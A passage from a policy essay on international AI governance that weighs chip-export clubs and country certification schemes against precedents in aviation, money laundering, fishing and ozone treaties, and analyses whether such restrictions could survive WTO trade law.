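A country that can't buy American chips may turn to China. O'Keefe expects his club to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions. In the inequality above, each such offer raises *b*, the chance of getting chips without complying.

For now, China has few chips to offer, so the exporters keep their leverage over buyers that want hundreds of thousands of chips, such as the Gulf states. But a small country might need only a few thousand, and China could probably spare that many to improve relations.

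O'Keefe responds by proposing that membership offer more than access to chips. The countries that gain most from AI would have to help the others, especially poorer ones. This aid could be subsidised access to frontier models, support for adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity for running them, training for local specialists, or cash. Recipients would choose the kinds of aid that suited them and help write the commitments from the beginning. These benefits would matter most to countries that buy few chips, because the threat of losing chips hardly affects them.

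The members would have to be generous for this to work. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear technology delivered less than promised, and that arms control bodies have often been underfunded.

A recipient could leave the club and keep any chips or model weights it had been given, but members can cut off subsidised access or reserved capacity at any time, which makes these better incentives for continued compliance. Recipients would then face the same risk as Anthropic's foreign customers, who lost access to two models within hours in June 2026 because of an American order. Some governments might therefore prefer slower Chinese chips in their own data centres. The members could offer a long notice period before any suspension, though this would also give a government that broke the rules more time to exploit its access.

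The draft treaty makes China, the rival supplier, a founding member. Chinese companies would then face the same presumption against selling to nonmembers as American ones, and *b* would fall for every country outside the treaty. But the United States and China would first have to agree on the rules, and each could veto later changes.

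## Country certification backed by trade limits in aviation, finance, fishing and ozone protection

No government has yet made AI trade depend on another country's safety rules, so evidence on whether this works has to come from other industries. Trager and colleagues modelled their certification scheme on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. The European Union assesses countries in a similar way before importing their fish, as did parties to the Montreal Protocol when trading in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

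| Scheme | Who judges | What a failing country loses | How it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation ratings | The US aviation regulator | New flights to the United States and some ticket sales through American airlines | Passes a new assessment |
| Money-laundering grey list | Governments in the Financial Action Task Force | Nothing formally, but foreign banks become warier | Completes an action plan and passes an inspection visit |
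| EU fishing cards | The European Commission, with EU ministers confirming the worst cases | Nothing after a yellow card; sales of its catch to the EU after a red one | Persuades the Commission that its controls work |
| Montreal Protocol | A meeting of the members | Trade with members in the controlled chemicals and some goods containing them | Joins, or proves that it complies anyway |

These penalties are much milder than the one Trager and colleagues propose for AI, which would ban imports of every good with uncertified AI in its supply chain. The Montreal Protocol's members considered a similarly broad ban and decided against it.

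### Rating other countries' aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, writes safety standards for international flights and has regularly audited governments against them since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors, and a record of fixing the problems those inspectors find. ICAO publishes the scores and warns other governments about serious failings, but it can't stop any country's planes from landing.

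Other governments penalize countries that fall short of the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators since 1992. It assesses any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flights with an American airline. The FAA tests these regulators against ICAO's standards rather than its own rules, so a country doesn't have to copy American law to pass. It rates a regulator Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't.

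When the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add flights or routes. American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican-operated flights under their own names and flight codes, and the FAA examined Mexican aircraft more closely, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment*. If a Category 2 country has no existing service to the United States, its airlines can't start flying there with their own planes and crews, though they can hire both from an airline that a competent regulator supervises.

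Mexico amended its aviation law, worked with FAA advisers and regained Category 1 in September 2023, almost 28 months after losing it. Travel was recovering from the pandemic at the time, and American airlines could add flights between the two countries while Mexican airlines could not. The penalty was therefore expensive for Mexico, even though it was mild. It was also profitable for the assessor's own airlines, which would give any country some reason to distrust a downgrade.

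The FAA's record makes that suspicion less plausible. It has downgraded friendly countries, including Israel in 2008 and India in 2014. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists China in Category 1 as of 18 April 2025, the same month the United States was tightening its chip controls on China. A government can evidently keep a safety rating separate from its rivalry with the country it rates, at least when its own citizens fly on the planes.

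It is harder to show that the ratings make flying safer. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022) offers as evidence that 90 percent of rated countries had reached Category 1, although many regulators had fallen short in the early assessments. But ICAO's audits began during the same period, and the EU started banning unsafe foreign airlines in 2006, so these pressures may explain much of the improvement. The FAA also drops countries from the list when their airlines stop serving the American market, which removes some of the weakest regulators from the count. A better test would compare accident rates in downgraded countries with those in similar countries that the FAA never rated.

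Shipping relies more on inspecting the ships themselves. A ship has to follow the safety rules of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries sell registration to owners who want light supervision. Regional groups of ports therefore inspect foreign ships and detain dangerous ones. They rank flag countries by how often each country's ships were detained over the past three years, not by anyone's opinion of its laws. Ships with badly ranked flags face more inspections, and the worst repeat offenders can lose access to the region's ports. This gives shipowners a reason to choose a better-ranked flag, so countries that supervise badly lose customers.

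### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the existing body most like the proposed AI organisation, because it judges how a government supervises private companies that outsiders can't easily inspect. About five experts from other governments study a country's laws, visit for roughly ten working days and draft a report. The FATF's members then settle the final text at a meeting at least 27 weeks later.

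Three times a year, the FATF publishes a *grey list* of countries that have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them, and a *black list* of countries that have made too little progress or won't cooperate. It asks its members to take extra precautions against black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict financial dealings with them. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for years.

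Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but many banks use software that sorts countries by risk. When the FATF adds a country to the list, its payments are more likely to need slow and expensive manual checks, and a foreign bank may decide that the business isn't worth the trouble. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces bank payments and investment from abroad by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. The fall is concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries that are more open to foreign trade and capital.

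The effect of listing is hard to estimate because countries are listed for having badly supervised financial systems, which might scare investors away even without a list. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list at some point. They compared each country's flows around the time of its listing with its flows at other times and with other countries' flows, and used an algorithm to choose which of many economic conditions to adjust for. They also looked for a sudden drop when the list was published, which is more likely to come from the listing itself because a country's underlying weaknesses change slowly. They found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost flows returned after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

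These results depend heavily on the adjustments. When Lagarda and Verastegui allowed only for fixed differences between countries and for changes over time that affect all of them, the fall in bank payments was too small to distinguish from chance. It reached about 2 percent only after they also adjusted for other economic conditions, including American interest rates. Those rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so it isn't clear why they should matter when the comparison already allows for worldwide changes. The data are also quarterly, so the fall could reflect other events in the same three months as a FATF announcement.

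Earlier research disagreed about whether listing had any effect. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Kudrle, who found little sign that listing affected 38 tax havens' share of world finance, and Collin and colleagues, who found, using monthly records of bank messages, that payments to grey-listed countries fell by 7 to 10 percent. At the high end, Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated an average fall in capital inflows of 7.6 percent of GDP. A finance minister can reasonably expect grey-listing to do harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain.

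The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that countries listed by the FATF were more likely than others to bring their laws against terrorist financing up to its standard. But laws are easier to change than practice. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 percent in 2012. Yet 97 percent of the countries it had assessed had low or moderate ratings for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing.

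Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF has responded by giving more weight to results in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. None of the capital-flow estimates tests whether money laundering fell. Some of the missing payments may have moved to cryptocurrencies or informal money traders, where they are harder to track.

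An AI certifier would also find it easier to review a country's AI law than to get the government to enforce it. After three decades, the FATF still struggles to get governments to enforce the laws it has persuaded them to pass.

### Yellow and red cards for fishing

Since 2010, most wild-caught sea fish entering the EU has needed a certificate from the country whose flag the boat flies, confirming that the catch was legal. The certificate is unreliable if that government doesn't police its boats. When the European Commission finds that a government isn't doing so, it issues a yellow card, a formal warning that lists problems to fix but doesn't restrict trade. If the government still doesn't act, the Commission can issue a red card. EU countries must then refuse fish caught by that country's boats, and European boats may no longer fish in its waters.

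By the end of 2022, the Commission had issued 29 yellow cards to 27 countries and territories. It had lifted 14 of them without issuing a red card, six had led to red cards, and nine were still open. Belize, Guinea and Sri Lanka had reformed enough to get their red cards lifted, but Cambodia, Comoros, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had not. Cameroon received a red card in January 2023.

Fourteen of the 20 yellow cards that had reached an outcome ended without any loss of trade. Thailand received a yellow card in April 2015, when it was one of the world's largest seafood exporters. It rewrote its fisheries law, put tracking devices on its larger boats and set up inspection centres at its ports, and the Commission lifted the card in January 2019. Reforms made under threat may not last once the threat is lifted. By late 2024, after lobbying by the fishing industry, the lower house of the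 Thai parliament had voted to loosen the rewritten law. Ghana and Panama each had a yellow card lifted and later received another.

The 70 percent figure probably overstates how well the scheme works, because the Commission chooses its targets and may prefer governments that it expects to respond. China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet and a poor reputation for controlling it, but as of 2025 it had never received a card. The countries that did get red cards were mostly small exporters, so Europe gave up little by banning their fish.

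Nobody knows how much illegal fishing the European Union's yellow and red cards prevented, because illegal catches don't appear in official statistics and boat owners can sell to less demanding markets or register their boats in another country. AI developers could similarly move their headquarters to a certified country or sell elsewhere. The United States runs a narrower scheme that allows imports of wild shrimp only from countries or fisheries that protect sea turtles. That law led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization.

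### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foam and electronics factories. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's trade clause, let a non-member keep trading if the members found that it fully complied with the limits.

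In May 1992 the members extended the import ban to a list of goods that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and gave themselves a year to apply it. The treaty also let them consider banning goods made *with* the chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 a panel of experts advised against such a ban. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that traces in some goods were very expensive for laboratories to detect, while electronics cleaned with CFCs carried no detectable traces. The members accepted the advice and have not used the option.

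Inspectors would have the same trouble with a car whose engineers had used an uncertified model to design the suspension.

The unused option of banning goods such as electronics may have been one of the treaty's most effective threats. South Korea made 36 percent of the CFCs and related chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on the chemicals alone would not have hurt it for long. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, mainly to the United States and Europe. It joined the treaty in 1992, a year before the members concluded that they couldn't enforce a ban on such goods. Governments now know about that conclusion, so a similar threat over AI would be less convincing.

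Researchers still disagree about how much trade restrictions contributed to the ozone treaty's success. The treaty included the restrictions from the start, but apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China said openly that they would join only if richer countries paid enough of the cost. The members responded with a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover those two countries. Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 countries by September 1997. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply.

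According to the OECD, the fund brought in India and China, and the trade restrictions then left almost every other country with too few trading partners outside the treaty. The OECD also says the effects of the two measures are impossible to separate. The order of events fits its account, but it would also fit if most countries had joined for the money. Every non-member faced the same restrictions on roughly the same dates, so researchers have no comparison group of countries that could stay outside without penalty. The negotiators meant the restrictions both to attract members and to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, but according to Brack, they later disagreed about which purpose was the main one.

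Another possibility is that the treaty succeeded because replacing CFCs turned out to be cheap. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that it could bring alternatives to market in about five years, given the right incentives. Industries had predicted that substitutes would be expensive and inferior, but some electronics companies saved money by redesigning their products to need no cleaning. But the treaty itself may have made substitutes cheaper. Dugoua (2021) found that patents and scientific articles on CFC substitutes rose sharply after the agreement, compared with those on similar chemicals it didn't cover. Companies had a reason to invest in alternatives once they knew their largest markets would close to CFCs.

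The Montreal Protocol also gave some members a grace period before they had to make cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, use of the main chemicals it controlled fell by 88 percent in the EU but rose by 95 percent in China, which was still in its grace period. China later phased them out, but in 2019 scientists sampling the air in South Korea and Japan traced much of an unexpected rise in one banned CFC to eastern China. They could detect the violation without China's help, and emissions soon fell again.

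### Evidence from 53 treaties

These cases are famous partly because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. For their broader 2022 review of treaties, Hoffman and colleagues searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*). The analysis covered 53 treaties.

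The studies measured outcomes as different as child labour and air pollution. To combine them, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the result's distance from zero relative to its uncertainty. A tiny effect in a very large study can therefore get the same score as a large effect in a small one.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that only trade and finance treaties consistently succeeded. Treaties in the other five fields, which included the environment, human rights and security, had no measurable effect on average. In those five fields, better results were associated with enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, but not with complaint procedures, oversight or transparency.

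That finding gives only limited support for attaching penalties to AI standards, because it rests on very few treaties. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did 2 of the 5 environmental treaties and none of the other 28. The case for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement, perhaps because members profit directly from complying with them.

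Even with a larger sample, it would be hard to tell whether penalties make treaties effective. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so a treaty with penalties could look effective because of who joined it. The review also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than after the treaty came into force. If penalties caused most of the effect, one would expect the opposite.

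The reviewers found hints that treaties negotiated among fewer countries work better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This supports the suggestion that a few major countries start an AI scheme and let others join later. The Montreal Protocol grew that way, from two dozen countries at its signing to nearly every country.

### Which conditions AI meets

In aviation and ozone protection, governments agreed on a standard before they penalized anyone for missing it. ICAO had been writing safety rules for decades before the FAA began rating countries, and the Montreal Protocol set percentages and dates for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals. But governments haven't agreed on which tests a frontier AI model must pass, and a country can't work towards a certificate until they do.

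Outsiders could also check at least some results without trusting the government they were judging, since inspectors can board ships and scientists can sample the air. Money laundering is much harder to observe, and finance is where good laws have most clearly failed to produce good results. AI is somewhere between these cases. Independent researchers can test a model after its release, and inspectors can count chips, but neither can see what a developer is training in private.

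The restrictions were easiest to apply where trade passed through a few gatekeepers. A plane can't land without permission, and most international payments go through a small number of large banks. Trade in AI chips meets this condition, and trade in paid AI services meets it fairly well, but trade in downloaded models and in products that companies merely designed with AI doesn't.

Most of the countries that gave way needed the market of the government judging them more than that government needed theirs. Mexico, Thailand and South Korea sold a great deal to the United States or Europe. India and China, which had large home markets, held out for money. AI could follow the same pattern. Certification backed by trade limits could work well on the dozens of countries that import chips and sell a few AI services, but most frontier developers are in the United States and China, the two countries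 that such pressure is least likely to move.

Countries that wanted to comply could usually get help. The FAA sent experts to Mexico, and the ozone fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. An AI scheme could offer similar help fairly cheaply to a country with no frontier developers, which mainly needs a law and a few trained officials. No such fund exists for AI, and one would do little for a leading country whose main loss from complying would be slower AI development.

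Finally, governments could sustain the penalties they imposed. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. The schemes described here mostly avoided that problem because their penalties were small or stopped trade in only one product. Governments could design AI penalties the same way. Following the FAA's approach, they could let a failing country keep selling its existing AI services and keep the chips it already has, but refuse new services and further chips until its regulator passes.

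## Whether world trade law permits these restrictions

A country that lost trade because it had no AI certificate could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's more than 160 members have promised not to restrict one another's trade, with listed exceptions. A ban on AI from uncertified countries would almost certainly break that promise, and a refusal to sell them chips probably would too. The government that imposed the restriction would then have to prove that an exception covered it.

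Trager and colleagues are more optimistic. In a legal appendix to their proposal, they argue that import and export controls on AI products and their inputs are "prima facie" compatible with trade law, or lawful unless someone shows otherwise. But in a WTO dispute, once a complainant shows that a ban breaks a rule, the defending government has to justify it. The appendix relies almost entirely on exceptions to the rules, so it supports only the weaker claim that governments might be able to justify these restrictions if they designed them well.

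A WTO complaint starts with formal consultations. If these haven't settled the matter after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel, usually of three trade specialists. Until December 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven, but it no longer has any members. Panels still follow most of its rulings, which are the best guide to what governments may do.

### The rules a restriction could break

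The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. Under its *most-favoured-nation rule*, a member that gives an advantage to one country's product must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every other member. A certification scheme makes the advantage conditional on another government's laws. Belgium set a similar condition when it charged a levy on imports bought by public bodies but exempted countries whose family allowances resembled its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and in 1952 a panel found the exemption inconsistent with the rule.

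The GATT's *national treatment* rule forbids a member to treat imported goods worse than like domestic ones once they have entered its market. Under this rule, a government can regulate dangerous AI products as strictly as it wants if it regulates its own companies equally strictly. A third rule, in Article XI, forbids members to ban or limit imports or exports by any means other than duties and taxes, and it explicitly covers import and export licences. It could therefore apply to both an AI import ban and a chip export licence.

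A separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), has its own most-favoured-nation rule, which covers nearly all services. According to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the duties to open a market and to treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than domestic ones apply only where a member has made a specific commitment.

Most members made their commitments in the 1990s, and some later found they had promised more than they realised. In *US–Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body held that a US commitment on "other recreational services" covered internet betting. In a 2009 case that Trager and colleagues cite, it held that China's commitment to open the distribution of sound recordings covered music downloads. A 1990s commitment on computer services could therefore easily cover today's AI chatbots.

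### Whether a model is a good or a service

Chips are goods, and so is a medical scanner with an AI model inside it. A chatbot that runs on servers abroad is a service. A downloaded model is harder to classify, because the same file would be part of a good if it arrived on a disk.

WTO members have never settled the question for digital products in general. From 1998 they repeatedly renewed a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions without agreeing on what the transmissions were. The moratorium has since lapsed, and the WTO's General Council reached no decision on it at an October 2026 meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

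Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers disagree about whether trade law covers AI at all, and assume for their argument that it does. If a downloaded model counts as a good, the GATT protects it automatically, but if it counts as a service under the GATS, a government that never opened the relevant sector has more freedom to keep it out. This classification matters less for a certification scheme than for most AI rules, because both treaties have a most-favoured-nation rule against treating trading partners differently, which the scheme does on purpose.

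### One import ban, step by step

Suppose the European Union bans medical scanners that run on a model trained in an uncertified country but admits otherwise identical scanners from certified countries. This unequal treatment breaks the most-favoured-nation rule, and the ban itself breaks Article XI of the GATT. The EU would then invoke the GATT's *general exceptions*, which excuse measures taken for listed purposes. The relevant exception covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health".

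The EU would have to show that its ban aims to protect life or health. Governments rarely lose at this step. The American advocacy group Public Citizen counted only one case in which a defence based on health or on conserving natural resources had failed it. A rule against models that could help someone make a pathogen should pass easily. A rule against biased or fraudulent AI would fit the health exception less well, though the exceptions for public morals or for enforcing consumer law might cover it.

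To decide whether a ban is necessary, judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much the ban contributes to that aim and how much trade it restricts. Trager and colleagues think that AI's dangers are serious enough to justify considerable restriction, and that the controls would probably pass this test if they were effective and followed agreed international standards.

The scanner ban's weak point is its contribution to protecting Europeans. A scanner's software doesn't answer questions about pathogens, so banning it protects people only if the lost sales persuade the exporting country's government to regulate AI. The EU would need evidence that such pressure works, and experience in aviation and fishing is encouraging but far from conclusive. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a government could rely on sound reasoning about future effects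 it couldn't yet measure. That ruling helps the EU, but Brazil was trying to reduce its own waste, not to change another country's laws. A ban on a chatbot that would help design a pathogen would be much easier to defend, because the product itself is dangerous.

The complainant can propose a less restrictive measure, and the EU must then show that it wouldn't protect people as well or isn't reasonably available. An obvious candidate is the approach in the EU's own AI Act, which admits products from any country if the provider meets its conditions. The EU could reply that it can't inspect a foreign developer during training, when the home regulator would be most useful. That is a good reply if the product is a frontier model, but not if it is a scanner.

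Under the opening clause of the general exceptions, a government cannot justify even a necessary ban if it applies the ban in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or that disguises protectionism. Many defences that pass the other steps fail this test.

### What the shrimp rulings allow

The American law on shrimp and sea turtles is the closest precedent for an AI import ban, since it also made market access depend on the exporting country's rules. Shrimp nets drown turtles unless the nets have an escape hatch called a turtle excluder device. The United States required its own boats to use the device and banned imports of wild shrimp from countries it hadn't certified. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban.

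In October 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a government could in principle make imports depend on another country's policies, and that the law concerned the conservation of turtles, which migrate through American and other waters. This supports Trager and colleagues' argument that the exceptions can cover how a product is made, since shrimp caught with and without the device look the same.

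But the United States lost because of how it had applied the law. Nearly every fault the judges found could recur in an AI scheme.

| Fault in the American shrimp ban | How an AI scheme could repeat it |
|---|---|
| Officials required essentially the same programme as the American one | Certifiers insist on one country's licensing system when another would be as safe |
| They refused shrimp caught with the right device if the country had no certificate | Members ban a carefully tested model because its home country has no certificate |
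| They negotiated seriously with some countries but not with the complainants | Founders invite allies to join and leave rivals out |
| They gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months | Members give their friends longer to pass an AI law |
| Countries had no hearing, written reasons or appeal | The certifying body rejects a country without explaining why |

The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It agreed to certify comparably effective programmes, admitted individual shipments of shrimp caught with the device, explained its decisions and offered to negotiate a turtle agreement in the Indian Ocean region. Malaysia challenged the revised version and lost in 2001. The Appellate Body held that the United States had to make serious efforts to reach an agreement, but didn't have to succeed before it restricted imports.

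A certification scheme could adopt most of these changes without becoming much less effective. The exception is admitting products from careful companies in uncertified countries, which would relieve the pressure on those countries' governments. A ban that excludes these products would put the most pressure on governments, but it would also be the hardest to defend under trade law.

The shrimp rulings also support an AI ban somewhat less than they appear to. The United States relied on the exception for exhaustible natural resources, which covers measures "relating to" conservation. An AI ban would probably have to pass the stricter health exception, which requires the measure to be "necessary". No WTO ruling has approved a country-wide ban under that exception as a way to press a government to improve its safety laws.

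### Online services and country lists

A ban on foreign chatbots would fall under the services treaty, whose general exceptions resemble those for goods and also cover public order. In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against remote betting. The Appellate Body treated a complete ban as a quota of zero on foreign suppliers, which broke the American commitment. But it accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and order. It rejected the argument that the United States should have consulted Antigua first, because talks with an uncertain outcome weren't a real alternative to the ban.

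The United States still lost part of the defence because it hadn't shown that its ban on remote betting on horse races applied to American companies as well as foreign ones. A separate law may have let American companies take those bets. AI regulators could make a similar mistake by barring untested foreign chatbots while letting domestic companies offer untested ones.

In *Argentina–Financial Services* (2016), Panama challenged Argentina's less favourable treatment of financial services from countries that didn't share tax information. The panel accepted that Argentina had a legitimate reason to protect its tax system. But Argentina had listed some countries as "cooperative" when they had only begun to negotiate an information agreement and weren't yet providing any information, which the panel found arbitrary. An AI certifier that gave a friendly government a certificate for promising to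 pass a law would risk the same finding.

The Appellate Body later set aside the panel's ruling on discrimination because the panel hadn't properly examined whether services from listed and unlisted countries were "like" one another. A government defending an AI ban might argue that a chatbot from an unregulated country isn't like one from a regulated country. That would be difficult if customers readily switched between them, because the test depends mainly on whether services compete. A panel would consider regulators' reasons for treating the services differently at a later stage, under the exceptions.

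Article VII of the services treaty suits certification better. It lets a member recognise licences or certificates granted in another country, either by agreement or on its own initiative. According to Cantore's *How Does it Feel to Be on Your Own?*, a member can apparently recognise some countries' standards and not others' without breaching the treaty, as long as it doesn't abuse this freedom. The member must give other countries an adequate chance to show that their standards also deserve recognition.

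Under this provision, Japan could accept an AI licence issued by a French regulator and reject one from a country with no competent regulator. But recognition normally saves a supplier from proving its competence again. It doesn't obviously permit a member to refuse all suppliers from an unrecognised country, even those that perform well in the member's own tests.

### When an AI standard counts as international

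The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers rules about product characteristics and production processes. It requires governments to base these rules on relevant international standards where they exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a rule is based on such a standard and serves an aim such as safety or national security, WTO judges presume that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could write such standards, which would make members' trade restrictions easier to defend.

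Whether an AI body could count as an international standardising body under WTO law depends partly on who may join. In *US–Tuna II* (2012), Mexico objected to the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", arguing that the United States should have used the standard of a dolphin conservation programme to which both countries belonged. The Appellate Body disagreed because new countries could join the programme only by invitation, and existing members had to agree on each invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality but couldn't prove it. The Appellate Body held that an international standardising body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, on equal terms and at every stage of developing a standard.

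A closed club's AI standards would therefore not earn the presumption, however good they were. This would apply to O'Keefe's proposed club if it admitted only democracies. If a few leading countries founded an organisation and later opened it to everyone, any standards they wrote before others could take part might not earn the presumption either. Trade law thus conflicts with the political advice to start small, yet starting small may be the only way to write demanding AI standards quickly.

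Governments could make the safety tests count as international standards by adopting them through an open body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, and leave the trade restrictions to a smaller group. The tests might then take longer to agree on and be less strict.

Even an open standards body wouldn't make the whole scheme lawful, because the presumption covers only unnecessary obstacles to trade, not discrimination between countries. The TBT Agreement also might not apply to a country ban. In 2014 the Appellate Body rejected the panel's ground for treating the EU's ban on seal products as a technical regulation. The ban's exceptions depended on who had hunted the seals and why, so it didn't set product characteristics. A ban based on whether the developer's home country has a certificate has even less to do with the product. Trager and colleagues have a stronger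 legal case if members write rules for testing models rather than for judging governments.

### One refusal of chips, step by step

Suppose the United States refuses to license the export of 10,000 AI chips to a company in an uncertified country, but would have licensed them for a company in a certified one. The difference in treatment seems to break the most-favoured-nation rule, which covers exports as well as imports, and the refusal itself seems to break Article XI.

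Lawyers are less sure than the wording of the two rules suggests. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, finds no WTO ruling on whether security-based export controls break either rule, and calls China's case against the American chip controls "a close call". Governments have used such controls since the 1940s, with few complaints. The United States could also argue that Article XI forbids only licences that share out a quota.

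Other evidence favours the complainant. Jaffe describes a 1988 case in which a panel found that Japan had restricted semiconductor exports merely by taking up to three months to issue licences. A later panel, ruling on Indian imports, held that any licence that officials may refuse at their discretion is a restriction. The WTO's procedures also require members to report all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one. This applies even to restrictions required by other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol.

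Refusing to export chips until the buyer's country passes a safety law would probably be more open to legal challenge than the controls that Jaffe examines. The long tolerance of Cold War controls may help a government that restricts exports for military reasons, but there is no comparable tradition of tolerating refusals of this kind.

The United States could again invoke the health exception, but it would face two precedents that it helped to create. In *China–Raw Materials* (2012), the United States, the EU and Mexico challenged Chinese limits on exports of materials such as bauxite, coke and zinc. China argued that some of the limits reduced pollution and so protected health. The panel found that they did little to achieve this and that China could cut pollution in ways that restricted trade less, such as stricter environmental rules for its own producers. In *China–Rare Earths* (2014),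 China defended its export quotas as a conservation measure. It lost because it had not imposed comparable limits on its own industry, and the quotas gave Chinese manufacturers an advantage.

American chip rules share some features with China's export quotas. A complainant would argue that the January 2026 conditions on sales to China put American customers first, much as the quotas kept materials in China for domestic manufacturers.

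Refusing to export chips on AI safety grounds would be easier to defend if the exporting country applied the same safety rules to its own data centres and developers. Senator Sanders's data centre bill would be hard to defend in this respect, because it demands that other countries have laws the United States hasn't passed. The exporting country would also have to explain why it couldn't allow the sale with conditions on how the buyer used the chips, as American officials have done with other customers.

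Jaffe points out that the panel in *China–Raw Materials* objected to China's licences partly because applicants had to submit an open-ended set of "other" documents. But the panel accepted that a licence could lawfully carry out a restriction that an exception already justified, if the licence added no further limits. Published certification criteria would therefore be safer than broad official discretion.

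### Whether the security exception fits

The GATT's *security exception*, Article XXI, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods that supply a military establishment, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause permits action that the United Nations Charter requires to maintain peace.

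The United States has long held that each member decides for itself whether the security exception applies. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licences discriminated against it and covered far more than war materials. It warned that almost anything could be a "possible element of war potential". The other governments rejected its complaint by 17 votes to 1 without deciding whether the licences broke the most-favoured-nation rule.

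For decades afterwards, governments rarely tested the exception. Cato Institute researchers, who favour free trade, say governments showed restraint for more than seven decades before restrictions justified by security grew rapidly.

A panel first interpreted Article XXI in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel rejected the argument, made by both Russia and the United States, that it couldn't review Russia's security claim. It let Russia judge its own security interests and what was necessary to protect them, provided Russia acted in good faith and the measures had a plausible link to those interests. But the panel had to decide whether an emergency existed. It found that one did and ruled for Russia.

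A 2020 ruling showed that a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari network's programmes. The panel accepted that relations with Qatar amounted to an emergency, but saw no plausible way that tolerating the piracy protected Saudi security.

In a series of cases in December 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium and of a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to carry the label "China". The Hong Kong panel described an emergency as a "breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations between countries and found that American concerns about human rights in Hong Kong did not meet that standard. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed.

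Kim (2025) reads the panels as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. On that view, the United States couldn't use the exception to defend its subsidies for domestic chip factories. The phrase "near-breakdown" covers slightly more, but probably not ordinary rivalry over technology.

Jaffe thinks the United States would do better to defend its chip controls under the clause on supplying a military establishment, which doesn't require an emergency. He notes reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, agree that this clause is the right one for peacetime controls, but would require the exporter to prove that the goods are traded for military use. They fear that a looser standard would let governments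 protect their industries in the name of security. No panel has yet ruled on the clause, so nobody knows how much proof would be needed for a chip that universities also buy.

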